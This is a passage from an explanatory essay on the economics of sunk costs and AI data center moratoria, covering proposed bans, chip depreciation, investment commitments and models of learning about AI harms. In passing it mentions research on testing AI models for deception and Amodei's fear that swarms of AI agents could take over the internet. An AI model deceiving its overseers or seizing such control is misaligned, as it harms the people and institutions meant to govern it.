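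The bill also has no end date. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, preventing job losses from AI, sharing the industry's wealth with the public, and protecting consumers and the environment from data centers. One of those laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly. Since Congress hasn't agreed even on far narrower AI rules, a company would have to plan for a stop lasting many years. Glazer's reasoning applies here too, because a ban that lasts until a later Congress repeals it is much more durable than one that expires.

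Support for a national moratorium grew during 2026. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed one in June (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*). On November 11 Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for one, according to a Washington Examiner article that appears in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*. His spokesperson said it should last until Congress guaranteed that data centers would not raise electricity rates, a far easier condition to meet than those in the Sanders bill.

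Six days later a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, and Chellie Pingree, who complained of higher energy costs, a strained grid and pollution. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that the complaint about costs was legitimate but a national moratorium was a blunt and expensive response. He would make developers pay for the extra power generation and transmission they need.

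### Stopping new projects only

A government could instead ban new projects and let builders finish what they have started. Suppose a data center costs $100 million to build and will be worth $120 million when complete, and a moratorium delays it by a year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a company that hasn't started loses about $1.8 million, because its $20 million gain arrives a year late. A company that has already spent $70 million would gain $90 million from finishing, so the same delay costs it about $8.2 million, plus the cost of guarding an idle site and paying off contractors. If those extra costs are high enough, even a temporary ban may lead the company to abandon a project that was worth finishing.

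New York's moratorium is much closer to a ban on new projects. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). The pause exempts projects whose applications the state had already accepted as complete and projects that need only local approval. It will last until the state finishes studying how the industry affects the power grid, water, air and nearby communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year.

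The New York order therefore has both features that make waiting valuable. It mostly affects companies that have not yet made their largest irreversible payments, and it produces information that the state can use to decide what to allow. The Sanders bill would also produce information by requiring quarterly reports on each data center's water, energy, noise and jobs, but even reassuring reports would not end the moratorium.

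Exempting projects already underway does reward companies that start early. If Congress spent a year debating such an exemption, builders would have a year to pour foundations, and the ban might cause the rush it was meant to prevent. Hochul avoided this by making her order take effect the day she signed it. Congress can't act that fast, but it could exempt only projects under construction before the bill was introduced. Anyone who started later would have done so at their own risk. The bill would also need to define construction strictly, so that a company could not qualify by digging one trench.

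The case for an exemption depends on the reason for the ban. If the worry is electricity bills, letting builders finish on condition that they pay for their own power would prevent most of the harm and save most of the value. If the worry is that companies will use new data centers to train dangerous models, an exemption is much harder to defend, because the centers now under construction will supply most of the new compute over the next year or two. Saving $10 million, or even $90 million, per site would be a poor reason to accept a substantially higher risk of catastrophe. But anyone who believes the risk is that large should also want to limit training in the data centers that are already running, which the Sanders bill would not do.

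## The case for ignoring past spending, and the defenses of honoring it

Suppose a national government is building a public supercomputer for AI research. Finishing it would cost another $1 billion, and the finished machine would be worth $800 million to the public. Nobody would buy the half-built one. Finishing would lose $200 million, so the government should stop. The minister in charge objects that the country has already spent $2 billion.

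Past spending cancels out, as it did for the half-built data center. The next table subtracts past sums of different sizes from both results.

| Already spent | Result of finishing | Result of stopping | Advantage of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$0.2 billion | $0 | $0.2 billion |
| $2 billion | −$2.2 billion | −$2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $20 billion | −$20.2 billion | −$20 billion | $0.2 billion |

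A cost that is the same for every available option is no reason to choose one over another, just as a restaurant's cover charge is no reason to order the fish over the chicken.

Richard Thaler, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, examined people's failure to follow this rule in his 1980 article *Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice*. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), the article first laid out his plan for bringing psychology into economics. In an example that the psychologists Arkes and Blumer adapted from it, someone with a ticket to a football game must decide whether to go in a blizzard. The ticket money is spent either way, so only the journey and the game should affect the decision. Thaler thought people see giving up as accepting a sure loss, and take risks to avoid one.

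Arkes and Blumer also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building new plants before opponents noticed. The executive expected that with "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", nobody in their right mind would stop the industry. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, but it is irrational only if it treats the amount already spent as decisive. Once the plants are partly built, finishing them may well be right, as with the company that starts building before the county decides.

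Defenders of honoring sunk costs rarely dispute that past spending drops out when options are compared. Most argue that it also changes something still to come, such as what people know about the project or what they expect of the spender. A few think the past matters in itself. Either way, a defense that works for a person may not work for a government, which spends other people's money.

### What past spending reveals

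McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to let past spending affect a decision, because that spending can be informative, affect a reputation, or leave too little money or time for anything else.

The first reason to consider past spending is that it can be evidence that a project is nearly finished. Suppose a government pays $100 million a year for research into a reliable test for deception in AI models. The work will take between one and ten years, with each length equally likely, and the test would be worth $400 million. The expected cost is $550 million, so the research isn't worth starting. But suppose an earlier government started it anyway, and after eight years there is still no test. Only one or two years of work can remain, at an expected cost of $150 million, so the government should continue.

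Past spending can also be evidence for stopping. Suppose the problem is equally likely to take two years or twenty, and the test would be worth $1.5 billion. The research is worth starting, because there is an even chance of getting the test for $200 million. If two years pass without a result, the government knows that the problem will take twenty. It should then give up, because the other 18 years would cost $1.8 billion, more than the test is worth.

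This defense applies fully to governments, because it depends on the project and not on who is paying. But the amount spent is only crude evidence that a project will succeed, and a prototype that passes its trials is much better evidence.

Past spending can also leave too little money or time to switch to a better option. If a town has spent $60 million of its $100 million budget on a mediocre computer system, it can afford the $40 million needed to finish it, but not $70 million for a better one. A national government can usually borrow, so this matters more to towns and to agencies with fixed budgets.

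### Reasons that nobody remembers

*Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) models an investor who estimates a project's value, pays to start it, and later learns what it will cost to finish. By then the investor has forgotten the estimate but remembers the starting cost. A high starting cost suggests that the forgotten estimate was high, because nobody would pay a lot to start a project that didn't look valuable.

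Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $200 million, and the investor originally expected finishing it to cost $40 million. The investor would have spent $20 million to start a project only if it looked worth at least $60 million, and such projects are worth $130 million on average. A project that cost $100 million to start must have looked worth at least $140 million, and such projects are worth $170 million on average. If finishing turns out to cost $150 million, the forgetful investor should finish the project that was expensive to start and drop the one that was cheap to start.

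A high starting cost can also be bad news, because a project that is expensive to start may be expensive to run. Baliga and Ely showed that either effect can be stronger. In their experiment, people who could see all the figures were less willing to finish after a high starting cost, while people who had to rely on memory were more willing.

Organizations lose knowledge when the people who made a decision leave. Baliga and Ely mention an aerospace company whose managers picked an engineer to become the in-house expert on a new technology. The managers moved to other divisions and the engineer returned to normal duties. When the technology turned out to be critical, nobody remembered that the company already had an expert, so it repeated the whole process. A new administration that inherits a half-finished AI program may know almost as little, but it has some reason to assume that its predecessor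 knew something.

How much reason past spending gives to finish a project depends on why the predecessor spent the money. A company that spent $100 million of its own money presumably expected to earn it back. A government may have been trying to please a region or constrain its successors, as in Glazer's model of durable projects. Suppose half of the projects that cost $100 million to start began for political reasons, regardless of their value. The average value would then fall from $170 million to $135 million, so the new administration shouldn't pay $150 million to finish one.

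Governments also have a cheaper way to avoid forgetting why they started a program, which is to publish their forecasts and reasons when it begins. Anyone who can read those learns little more from how much has been spent.

### Promises and habits

A reputation for persistence can save a state money. Suppose a company builds a power plant for a public data center because the state has promised to buy the electricity for 20 years. If the state breaks that promise once the plant is running, the next company will want a higher return for the risk. An extra 2 percentage points on $1 billion of later projects would cost the state $20 million a year. That is a future cost of stopping, so the completion rule should include it.

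The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics center, describes how a tendency to honor sunk costs can make a promise believable. If a woman's friends know she hates to waste money, she can convince a doubtful friend that she will come to a concert by showing him that she has bought a ticket. Having bought it also makes her more likely to go. A government can likewise try to make its promises believable by spending heavily at the outset. Unlike the concertgoer, who binds only herself, a government may bind successors whom voters elected to do something else.

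Keeping promises is also different from never stopping. Suppose a contractor is halfway through a public building that will be worth $80 million when finished and nothing until then. A government that follows the completion rule will pay at most $80 million to finish it, while one that never stops will pay whatever the contractor demands, and contractors will soon learn this. The nuclear executive's plan would work on such a government every time, even when the project wasn't worth finishing.

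Investors need to know in advance what they will get if a government stops a project, but they don't need it to finish every project. A contract can set that amount as a fixed cancellation fee. A government that wanted to reassure AI companies could likewise announce which test results would lead it to order a pause. If a model then produced those results, the government would be keeping its promise by ordering the pause.

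### When stopping embarrasses the person who decides

The reputation at stake often belongs to an official. In *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, Prendergast and Stole (1996) modeled a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, the manager exaggerates how much he knows. Later he becomes too reluctant to change his investments when new information arrives, because a change would suggest that his earlier judgment was poor.

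Suppose half of all officials are able and choose good projects 90 percent of the time, while the other half do so 60 percent of the time. An official who cancels her own project admits to a bad choice, so voters who know these figures should lower their estimate of the chance that she is able from 50 percent to 20 percent. Canceling would badly hurt her career even if it saved the public $50 million and was the right decision for them.

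So she continues. This is *escalation of commitment*, which means putting more into a failing course after bad news, for whatever reason. She commits no fallacy here, because she has understood her own interests correctly. The online essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* gives a similar explanation for Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding after it was clear that it would lose money. In the essay's account, continuing served the politicians and officials in charge.

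A reversal is less damaging if something has visibly changed. When Amodei abandoned his view of a pause, he said that models had become rich enough to learn from, which left open the possibility that he had been right in 2023. With an election near, keeping his position on data center permits might have hurt Governor Abbott more than changing it.

It is also easier to abandon a project when others are abandoning theirs. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2013) presents a real options model in which people put off abandoning bad projects to protect their reputations. When a publicly visible shock forces a few of them to quit, many others quit too, including some whom the shock didn't affect, because quitting then looks like bad luck. The prospect of being able to quit this way makes people hold on even longer beforehand,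 so "living dead" projects accumulate.

If companies canceled dozens of data centers in the month after interest rates jumped, some of those projects would probably have been hopeless long before the jump. A similar explanation might account for how quickly the biggest laboratories backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, or they might have agreed with him.

Sparing an official embarrassment doesn't justify continuing a project, and because embarrassment could sway the official, the public has a reason to let somebody else decide. A reviewer who had no part in starting the supercomputer loses nothing by recommending that the government stop.

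### Redeeming past sacrifices

The philosopher Thomas Kelly comes closer to defending the past for its own sake in *Sunk Costs, Rationality, and Acting for the Sake of the Past* (2004). He argues that what people do now can change what past events amounted to, though not the events themselves. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of his examples, in which one might prefer that the significant sacrifices others have made for some valuable goal not be in vain.

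Suppose several families gave up their farms so that the government could build a center for AI safety research. Their loss will have contributed to something if the center opens and does good work, but it will have been for nothing if the government abandons the project. Anyone who cares about that difference has more reason to finish the center than if the land had been empty.

In the completion rule, this would add a term *R*, for the value of redeeming the sacrifice, to the benefit of finishing:

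*B* − *C* + *R* > *S*.

Kelly has in mind a wish that past sacrifices help achieve the goal for which people made them, so *R* is worth something only if the project succeeds. With a 10 percent chance of success, finishing offers a tenth of that value on average, and it may require new sacrifices that also achieve nothing. In war, continuing to fight redeems the deaths of troops only if it achieves what they died for. *The 'sunk-cost fallacy'*, a 2006 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, describes how this reasoning goes wrong when people feel that troops haven't died in vain as long as the fighting continues, no matter how disastrous the results.

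Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) notes that Kelly is more concerned to defend actions that people usually describe as honoring sunk costs than to defend honoring them. That seems right, since he claims that achieving a goal can be worth more because of what people gave up for it, not that having spent $2 billion is a reason to spend another billion.

A government can have this reason too, but less often than a person can. It applies to people who gave something up for a goal and still want it achieved. It hardly applies to ordinary taxes, which people must pay whether or not they support the project, and even less to the hundreds of billions of dollars technology companies invested in the hope of profit. If the farming families would rather have their land back, finishing the center does not honor them. And if finishing would lose $200 million, the taxpayers bearing that loss might reasonably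 prefer to compensate the families and stop.

### Wanting a respectable history

Doody (2020) begins *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* with the puzzle of why people feel an urge to use some things they have paid for but not others. A woman who has paid $100 for an opera ticket and no longer feels like going may well go anyway, although she would have stayed at home if she had found the ticket in the street. But a camper who has rented an expensive raincoat feels no urge to wear it in bright sunshine, and a homeowner feels no urge to burn down the house to get some use out of the fire insurance. The money is gone in each case, so its loss alone can't explain the urge.

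Doody's explanation is that going to the opera hides a failure he calls "diachronic misfortune". People suffer it when they end up with something worse, by their own standards, than they could have had by choosing differently earlier, even if the only cause is bad luck. At the opera, nobody can tell that the woman would rather be at home, so she looks like someone who wanted a ticket and used it. The camper can't hide the failure, because everyone can see that it isn't raining.

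He then argues that it is reasonable to want to hide such misfortunes. People need others to cooperate with them, and they look for partners who are predictable and usually succeed. Someone who wastes a ticket has either changed her mind or lost a bet about what she would feel like doing, and neither makes her look like a good partner. Doody thinks humans have therefore come to want a respectable history for its own sake. He compares this to the taste for sweet things, which people acquired because sugar provides energy but also satisfy with sweeteners that provide none. If the woman cares more about her history than about an evening at home, she isn't being irrational.

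Doody himself raises the worry that this isn't really honoring a sunk cost. If unused opera tickets exploded, it would be sensible to use them, but to avoid the explosion, not because of the $100 they cost. His evolutionary story is also speculative, as he says, and it does more to explain why people have the desire than to show how much weight it deserves.

The argument fails almost completely for a government. The woman at the opera gives up her own evening to keep her history respectable, but an official who keeps a failed program going for the same reason spends public money and hides from voters what they need to know to judge him. Doody holds only that the desire for a respectable history can justify persisting when nothing else outweighs it, and wasting $50 million of other people's money usually outweighs it.

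His explanation is more useful to governments as a guide to which failures are easy to hide. Anyone can see that a bridge has no traffic, but a program meant to secure "leadership in AI" can seem close to success for years. Doody cites several studies in which sunk costs influenced people significantly less when they could see clearly that further investment would leave them worse off than never having started. A government could make its own failures that clear by publishing a measurable goal at the start, such as the number of scientists who should be using the supercomputer within two years.

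### When the past counts in itself

Imagine two governments with identical half-built supercomputers. They know the same things about the project, have made the same promises, have the same amount of money left and face the same voters. One paid $2 billion for its machine, and the other received it as a gift from an ally. If a defense of honoring sunk costs depends only on future consequences, it must support the same choice for both.

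Most of the defenses of honoring past spending concern the future. Evidence about the remaining cost, a promise to investors and a nearly empty budget would matter equally to both governments, however they came by them. Forgotten reasons for the original spending would too, if both governments had the same clues about the machine's value. An official's fear of embarrassment also concerns the future, but only the official's own, and the public has no reason to spend money to prevent that embarrassment.

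Only two wishes could make the governments choose differently. One is the wish to redeem a sacrifice, if people gave something up to pay the $2 billion and nobody gave up anything for the gift. This can be a good reason for a government, within the limits already described. The other is the wish to have a respectable history even when no one is watching, which is a private taste that a minister should not satisfy through public policy.

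The minister may still have a case for finishing the supercomputer, but having already spent $2 billion is not itself a reason to finish. The minister has to name the promise, the evidence or the sacrifice involved, and explain why it is worth more than the $200 million that finishing would lose.

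## How hard computing capacity is to undo

Under the completion rule, a data center is worth finishing or keeping only if its future net benefits exceed its salvage value. That value depends mostly on how well AI chips hold their price. Companies still have a choice about money they have promised but not yet paid.

### The parts of a data center

The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in *The Cost of Compute* (2025) that about 60 percent of worldwide investment in AI data centers through 2030 would go to chips and other computing hardware. Another 25 percent would go to power and cooling, and 15 percent to land, materials and site work. These are industry-wide averages that include power plants and transmission lines a utility may own, so the split at a single site can be quite different.

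| Part | Share of cost | Typical useful life | Resale and other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing hardware | 60% | 3–6 years (disputed) | Other AI companies and scientific computing |
| Power and cooling equipment | 25%, including the grid connection | Often 20 years or more | Other data centers and factories |
| Grid connection | Included above | Decades | Cannot move, but passes to the site's next owner |
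| Land and building | 15% | 25–40 years for the building | Another data center, or a warehouse at a large discount |

A grid connection has no value away from its site, but it may be the main reason to buy the site. IREN and Cipher began as bitcoin miners and later turned to AI. Their mining machines can't run AI models, but their sites already had power. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power.

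Those sites were valuable because of a shortage. If demand for AI failed, many owners would try to sell at once and prices would fall. A building moratorium would raise the price of working data centers, since nobody could build new ones to compete with them. But a half-built site that no buyer could legally finish might be worth little more than the equipment on it.

### How fast chips lose value

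Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, which accountants call depreciation. A company that buys $60 million of chips records a cost of $10 million a year if it expects them to last six years, or $20 million a year if it expects them to last three. Assuming a longer life therefore makes profits look higher in the early years.

In January 2025, Amazon cut the expected life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta also changed its estimate that month, but raised it for certain servers to five and a half years, which it expected to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

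Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that big technology companies were assuming far too long a useful life for their computing equipment, because new chips arrive every two or three years. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Falling rents suggest that AI chips lose value quickly. Nvidia's H100 chip rented for as much as $8 an hour in 2023 and for about $2 at some suppliers by late 2024, according to Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s* (2024). But the higher price partly reflected a shortage, so the fall overstates how fast the chip aged. Other chips have held their value better. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that after one customer's contract for H100s expired, it rented out the same chips at about 95 percent of the original price. Google said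 that some of its own AI chips were still fully in use after seven or eight years.

Both sides can be right, because a chip may stay in use long after it has lost most of its value. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to run, so its owner earns $1.50. If better chips push the rent down to $1, the owner earns only 50 cents, a fall of two-thirds, but will keep the chip running because it still brings in more than it costs to run. Google's continued use of its old chips shows that chips can last eight years, but not that anyone would pay much for them. CoreWeave's rental price is better evidence of value, although CoreWeave needs lenders to believe its chips last.

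### How much stays sunk

The next table estimates how much of the $100 million cost of a data center its owner could not recover by selling it. The estimate uses McKinsey's cost shares and assumes that power and cooling equipment loses value evenly over 20 years, and land and buildings over 30.

| Sold after | Chips last six years | Chips last three years | Chips last three years and buyers pay half price |
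|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $12 million | $22 million | $61 million |
| 3 years | $35 million | $65 million | $83 million |
| 5 years | $59 million | $69 million | $84 million |

The state of the market matters most in the first year, when halving the sale price nearly triples the sunk amount. After three years, the sunk amount varies by $30 million depending on which estimate of chip life is right. All these figures are probably somewhat low, because a buyer won't pay for installation work that has to be done again elsewhere. A sunk cost isn't necessarily a loss, since the center may have earned its owner plenty of money in the meantime.

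Short-lived chips also make the decision to build compute less permanent. To keep the center at full capacity, the owner must spend about $10 million a year on new chips if they last six years, or $20 million if they last three. None of that money is sunk until the owner spends it. A country that built too much compute could let much of it wear out within several years, though the power lines would remain for decades.

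That is fast enough to correct a bad investment but may be much too slow to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

### Money spent, owed and announced

Companies had spent about $1.5 trillion on AI infrastructure by October 2026, according to Collins's *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem* (2026). They can recover that money only by using or selling what they bought.

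In *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), David Roche estimated that the large American cloud companies and AI laboratories had about $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments for data centers and chips. He put their lease commitments at about $900 billion, on top of $248 billion in lease liabilities already on their balance sheets. Only the amount a company would still owe after canceling a contract is unavoidable.

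Roche also counts $356 billion of long-term debt. Adding it to past spending would count some dollars twice, because companies borrowed partly to pay for what they have already built. His headline figure of more than $3.1 trillion invested in American AI since 2013 also overstates past spending, because it includes commitments that companies have not yet paid.

Far more spending is planned but not committed. The research firm Gartner expects AI companies to invest another $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030, as Gibson reported in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). Some of that will pay for existing contracts, so it overlaps with Roche's figures. But companies don't have to spend what Gartner forecasts, and forecasts can change quickly. Gartner raised its estimate of data center systems spending in 2030 by 58 percent, to $2.16 trillion, in a single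 quarterly update, according to the Software Strategies Blog.

OpenAI's spending plans show how much of an announced figure a company can withdraw. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The second figure is 57 percent lower, and the $800 billion difference is more than Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together expected to spend in 2026.

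However, the new target covers a shorter period. If OpenAI had planned to spend the $1.4 trillion evenly, it would have spent about $900 billion by the end of 2030, so the comparable cut is closer to a third. The cut would be smaller still if OpenAI had planned to spend most of the money in the later years. Hundreds of billions of dollars in "commitments" may therefore be flexible, but the revision doesn't show that OpenAI canceled $800 billion of contracts.

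Planned data centers are also the most exposed to politics. After the November elections, the technology analyst Dan Ives estimated that at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States would never go ahead, according to Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026). Up to another 20 percent could take much longer to get approved. Ives still expected the big technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

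Some of the canceled American projects may reappear abroad. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that every large cloud company was considering building outside the United States. If a company moves a blocked data center to another country, a state that blocked it to protect its water supply has still succeeded, but a government that blocked it to limit dangerous AI may have achieved little.

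### What training chips can do instead

A ban on training stronger models need not leave chips idle, because the chips that train a model can also run the finished model for customers, which is called inference. Gartner (2025) forecast that inference would account for 55 percent of spending on rented AI computing in 2026.

MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, argue that companies should make this switch anyway. They think existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and that revenue comes from inference. In their view, OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on training because each fears the other will pull ahead, and a slowdown in data center construction would ease that fear by making it harder for either to pull ahead.

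The switch would still cost chip owners money. If a laboratory uses half its chips for training and moves them all to inference, its capacity to serve customers doubles but the number of customers does not, so prices would probably fall. In the earlier example, a fall in rent from $2 to $1 an hour cuts the owner's earnings by two-thirds, though the owner still does much better than if the chips sat idle. The fast networks that link thousands of chips for a large training run would also lose some value, because inference usually needs fewer chips to work together.

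Demand may not grow fast enough to fill the gap either. MacCarthy and Klaus point out that companies are switching to cheaper models and restricting employees' use of expensive ones. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

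A ban on training is therefore much easier to undo than a ban on building, at least for the equipment. If the government lifted a training ban, laboratories could move their chips back to training without waiting years for new sites and power lines, but being able to switch so easily also makes the ban easier to break.

### Gartner's estimate of possible write-downs

On October 14, 2026, Gartner warned that by the end of 2030 companies might have to write down over $3.5 trillion of their spending on AI infrastructure. In a write-down, or impairment, a company lowers an asset's value in its accounts because the asset will earn less than expected.

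Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of AI capital spending from 2025 through 2030, according to Hong's *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (2026). Data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of the decade to cover announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return. Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

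A company that earns 8 percent has missed the 12 percent target but still made money, so the gap isn't a forecast of losses. The deadline also counts against recent purchases, since a chip bought in December 2030 would have had no time to earn anything, and Gartner expects annual spending to be highest that year, at nearly $2 trillion. Even so, the 12 percent target can't explain the whole shortfall, because $3.6 trillion is less than half of the capital spending alone.

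The revenue forecast is harder to judge. Gartner predicts that companies owning significant AI infrastructure will earn less than half of all AI revenue, because most companies that specialize in AI own little infrastructure. But a laboratory without data centers has to rent them, so the result depends on how much of its income it pays to their owners. A company can also profit from AI without selling it, as Meta does when it uses AI to choose which advertisements to show.

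Most of the money at risk is not yet sunk. Gartner's forecasts imply that companies will have spent about $1.5 trillion in 2025 and 2026 combined. Even if all of that proved worthless, at least $2 trillion of the $3.5 trillion in Gartner's warning would still be unspent at the start of 2027. The warning assumes that companies keep spending at their current pace, so it is mainly a reason to reconsider future purchases, not to keep building.

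### The fall in technology shares

Technology shares peaked on October 6, 2026, and fell sharply in November. On November 5, two days after the elections, the Nasdaq Composite index was down 5.2 percent at midday, a loss of more than $3 trillion by Oreskovic's account. An index of chip companies fell as much as 11.2 percent that day (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). In the week ending November 20, the Nasdaq lost 10 percent, its worst week since March 2020 (NPR, *The AI boom had a really bad week*, 2026).

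Shares then recovered much of the loss. The Nasdaq gained more than 8 percent over the last six trading days of November and ended the month down 3.8 percent, according to The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026). On December 1 the S&P 500, a broader index, was 5.3 percent below its October record, but Nvidia was about 34 percent below its own record, according to AP's *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). AI shares fell again on December 4, after the news about OpenAI's revenue.

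Trump blamed the Democrats' victory. Investors had reason to think the victory would slow construction, since analysts at the bank UBS estimated that possible pauses put at risk about 30 percent of the American data center capacity expected in 2028. MacCarthy and Klaus call Trump's explanation a rewriting of history. They think investors had already realized that AI revenue would not match the spending, and note that CoreWeave's shares fell 17 percent in October, soon after Gartner published its estimate.

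Interest rates are another explanation. The Federal Reserve raised them in September for the first time in more than three years, and AI companies need to borrow billions of dollars to build data centers. NPR also mentions turmoil in Nvidia's leadership.

The timing suggests a mixture of these causes. Chip shares had already fallen 20 percent before the elections, as the investment firm State Street noted in Mawson's *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms* (2026). The Democrats' victory can't have caused that fall by itself, although some investors may have expected them to win. State Street thinks the elections sped up a fall that was already underway, which fits the sharp drop on November 5 better than either explanation alone.

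On the first day of trading after the elections, shares in companies that supply AI infrastructure fell, while shares in the big technology companies that pay for it rose. Investors may have thought that limits on building new data centers would hurt chip sellers but make existing data centers more valuable, or they may simply have been glad that the big companies would spend less. The pattern lasted only a day, and on Thursday both groups fell.

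Under the completion rule, a fall in share prices doesn't by itself make a half-built data center less worth finishing. The fall matters if it shows that demand will be weaker or raises the cost of borrowing the money still needed. It should affect projects that have not started more, because their owners still have to raise the whole sum. Brian Levitt of the investment firm Invesco thinks the fall is not a bubble bursting and that a slower pace could make the AI buildout healthier.

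### Who pays if demand fails

The owners of computing capacity lose first. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have other profitable businesses, so they could absorb large losses without failing. Smaller companies known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, mostly rent out AI computing and have borrowed heavily to do it. Gartner predicts that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030.

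When a neocloud can't pay its debts, its lenders share the loss. Investors evidently saw that risk growing in early November, when the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Roche describes arrangements in which the loss can fall on a large technology company, because it has guaranteed the borrowing of a separate entity that buys the chips and builds the data center.

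A data center can keep running after its owner goes bankrupt. Suppose a neocloud spends $100 million on one, then goes bankrupt, and its lenders sell the data center for $40 million. The new owner can charge much lower prices and still make a profit. Some customers may be laboratories that want to train stronger models. A financial crash could therefore slow the construction of new compute while making existing compute cheaper, so it would be a poor substitute for limits on training.

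Electricity customers can lose money on a data center even if they never invested in AI. A utility may build a substation and power lines for the data center and recover the cost over decades through all its customers' bills. If the data center closes early or never opens, households and other businesses may have to pay the data center's share of that cost.

Ohio's utility regulator tried to prevent this in July 2025 by approving special terms for new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio. Those that need more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they sign up for, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years for the data center to build up its use. Companies must also show that they can afford the payments and pay a fee if they cancel.

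After the rule took effect, the data center demand that AEP Ohio expected fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which showed how many plans were only tentative. Some companies had probably asked for power in several places while intending to build in only one, which is easy to do when a request carries no obligation. A utility that had built for all 30 gigawatts would have made an expensive and largely irreversible mistake.

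Minimum payments still leave other customers with some of the risk, because power equipment can last much longer than the contract. Suppose a utility spends $40 million on a substation and recovers the cost evenly over 40 years, ignoring interest. If the data center never uses any power and leaves after 12 years, its minimum payments cover at most about $10 million. Unless another large customer takes over the connection, other customers must pay the remaining $30 million.

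## What a pause costs, what it teaches and whether it can be lifted

The value of a pause depends on how people learn about AI's harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that this learning happens in the lab, but the economist Joshua Gans replies that people may learn only by using AI.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this over two periods. Suppose each period is a year, and using AI everywhere brings society $1 billion of benefits a year. If AI turns out to be harmful, it also does $3 billion of damage a year. Benefits and damage in the second year count for 90 percent as much as those in the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first year equals the share of the economy that uses it. Society would therefore learn for certain whether AI is harmful by using it everywhere, but would have only a 10 percent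 chance of discovering any harm by using it in a tenth of the economy, and no chance if it banned AI.

Write μ for the probability that AI is harmful. If society can drop AI after the first year, adopting it everywhere at once is worthwhile when

1 − 3μ + 0.9 × (1 − μ) > 0.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first year. The last term is the second year's benefit, which society receives only if AI is harmless, because otherwise it stops using AI. The condition holds when μ is below about 49 percent. If society learned nothing from using AI, the limit would be 33 percent. When μ is between those two figures, society should accept an expected loss in the first year to find out whether AI is safe.

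If society can't drop AI, a harmful technology costs it another $2 billion, net of benefits, in the second year. Full adoption is then best only when μ is below about 21 percent. Between about 21 and 37 percent, society should adopt AI in only part of the economy, and above that it should not adopt AI at all.

These figures come from Gans's expression for society's expected gain. The conference draft of his paper gives the first limit as (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* − δ*b*), where *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and δ the weight on the second year. That formula would give 90 percent, but the denominator that follows from his expression is *d* + δ*b*, which gives 49 percent. Anyone using the formula should check it against the version that the journal *Economic Policy* published in 2025.

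The next table adds lab learning to the comparison. It gives the highest probability of harm at which society should adopt AI everywhere immediately.

| How society learns | AI can be dropped later | AI can't be dropped later |
|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | 33% | 33% |
| Only by using AI | 49% | 21% |
| From laboratory tests that find any harm within a year | 33% | 21% |

The last two rows differ more than the right-hand column shows. Suppose the probability of harm is 30 percent and adoption is permanent. If laboratory tests will settle within a year whether AI is harmful, society should wait for them. If society can learn this only by using AI, it should adopt AI in about 59 percent of the economy now.

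Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs and building materials, but less well when AI changes how people behave. A chatbot might discourage pupils at first by making schoolwork harder to assess, but help them later through individual teaching. A short test could miss the later benefit and keep a useful product out of schools.

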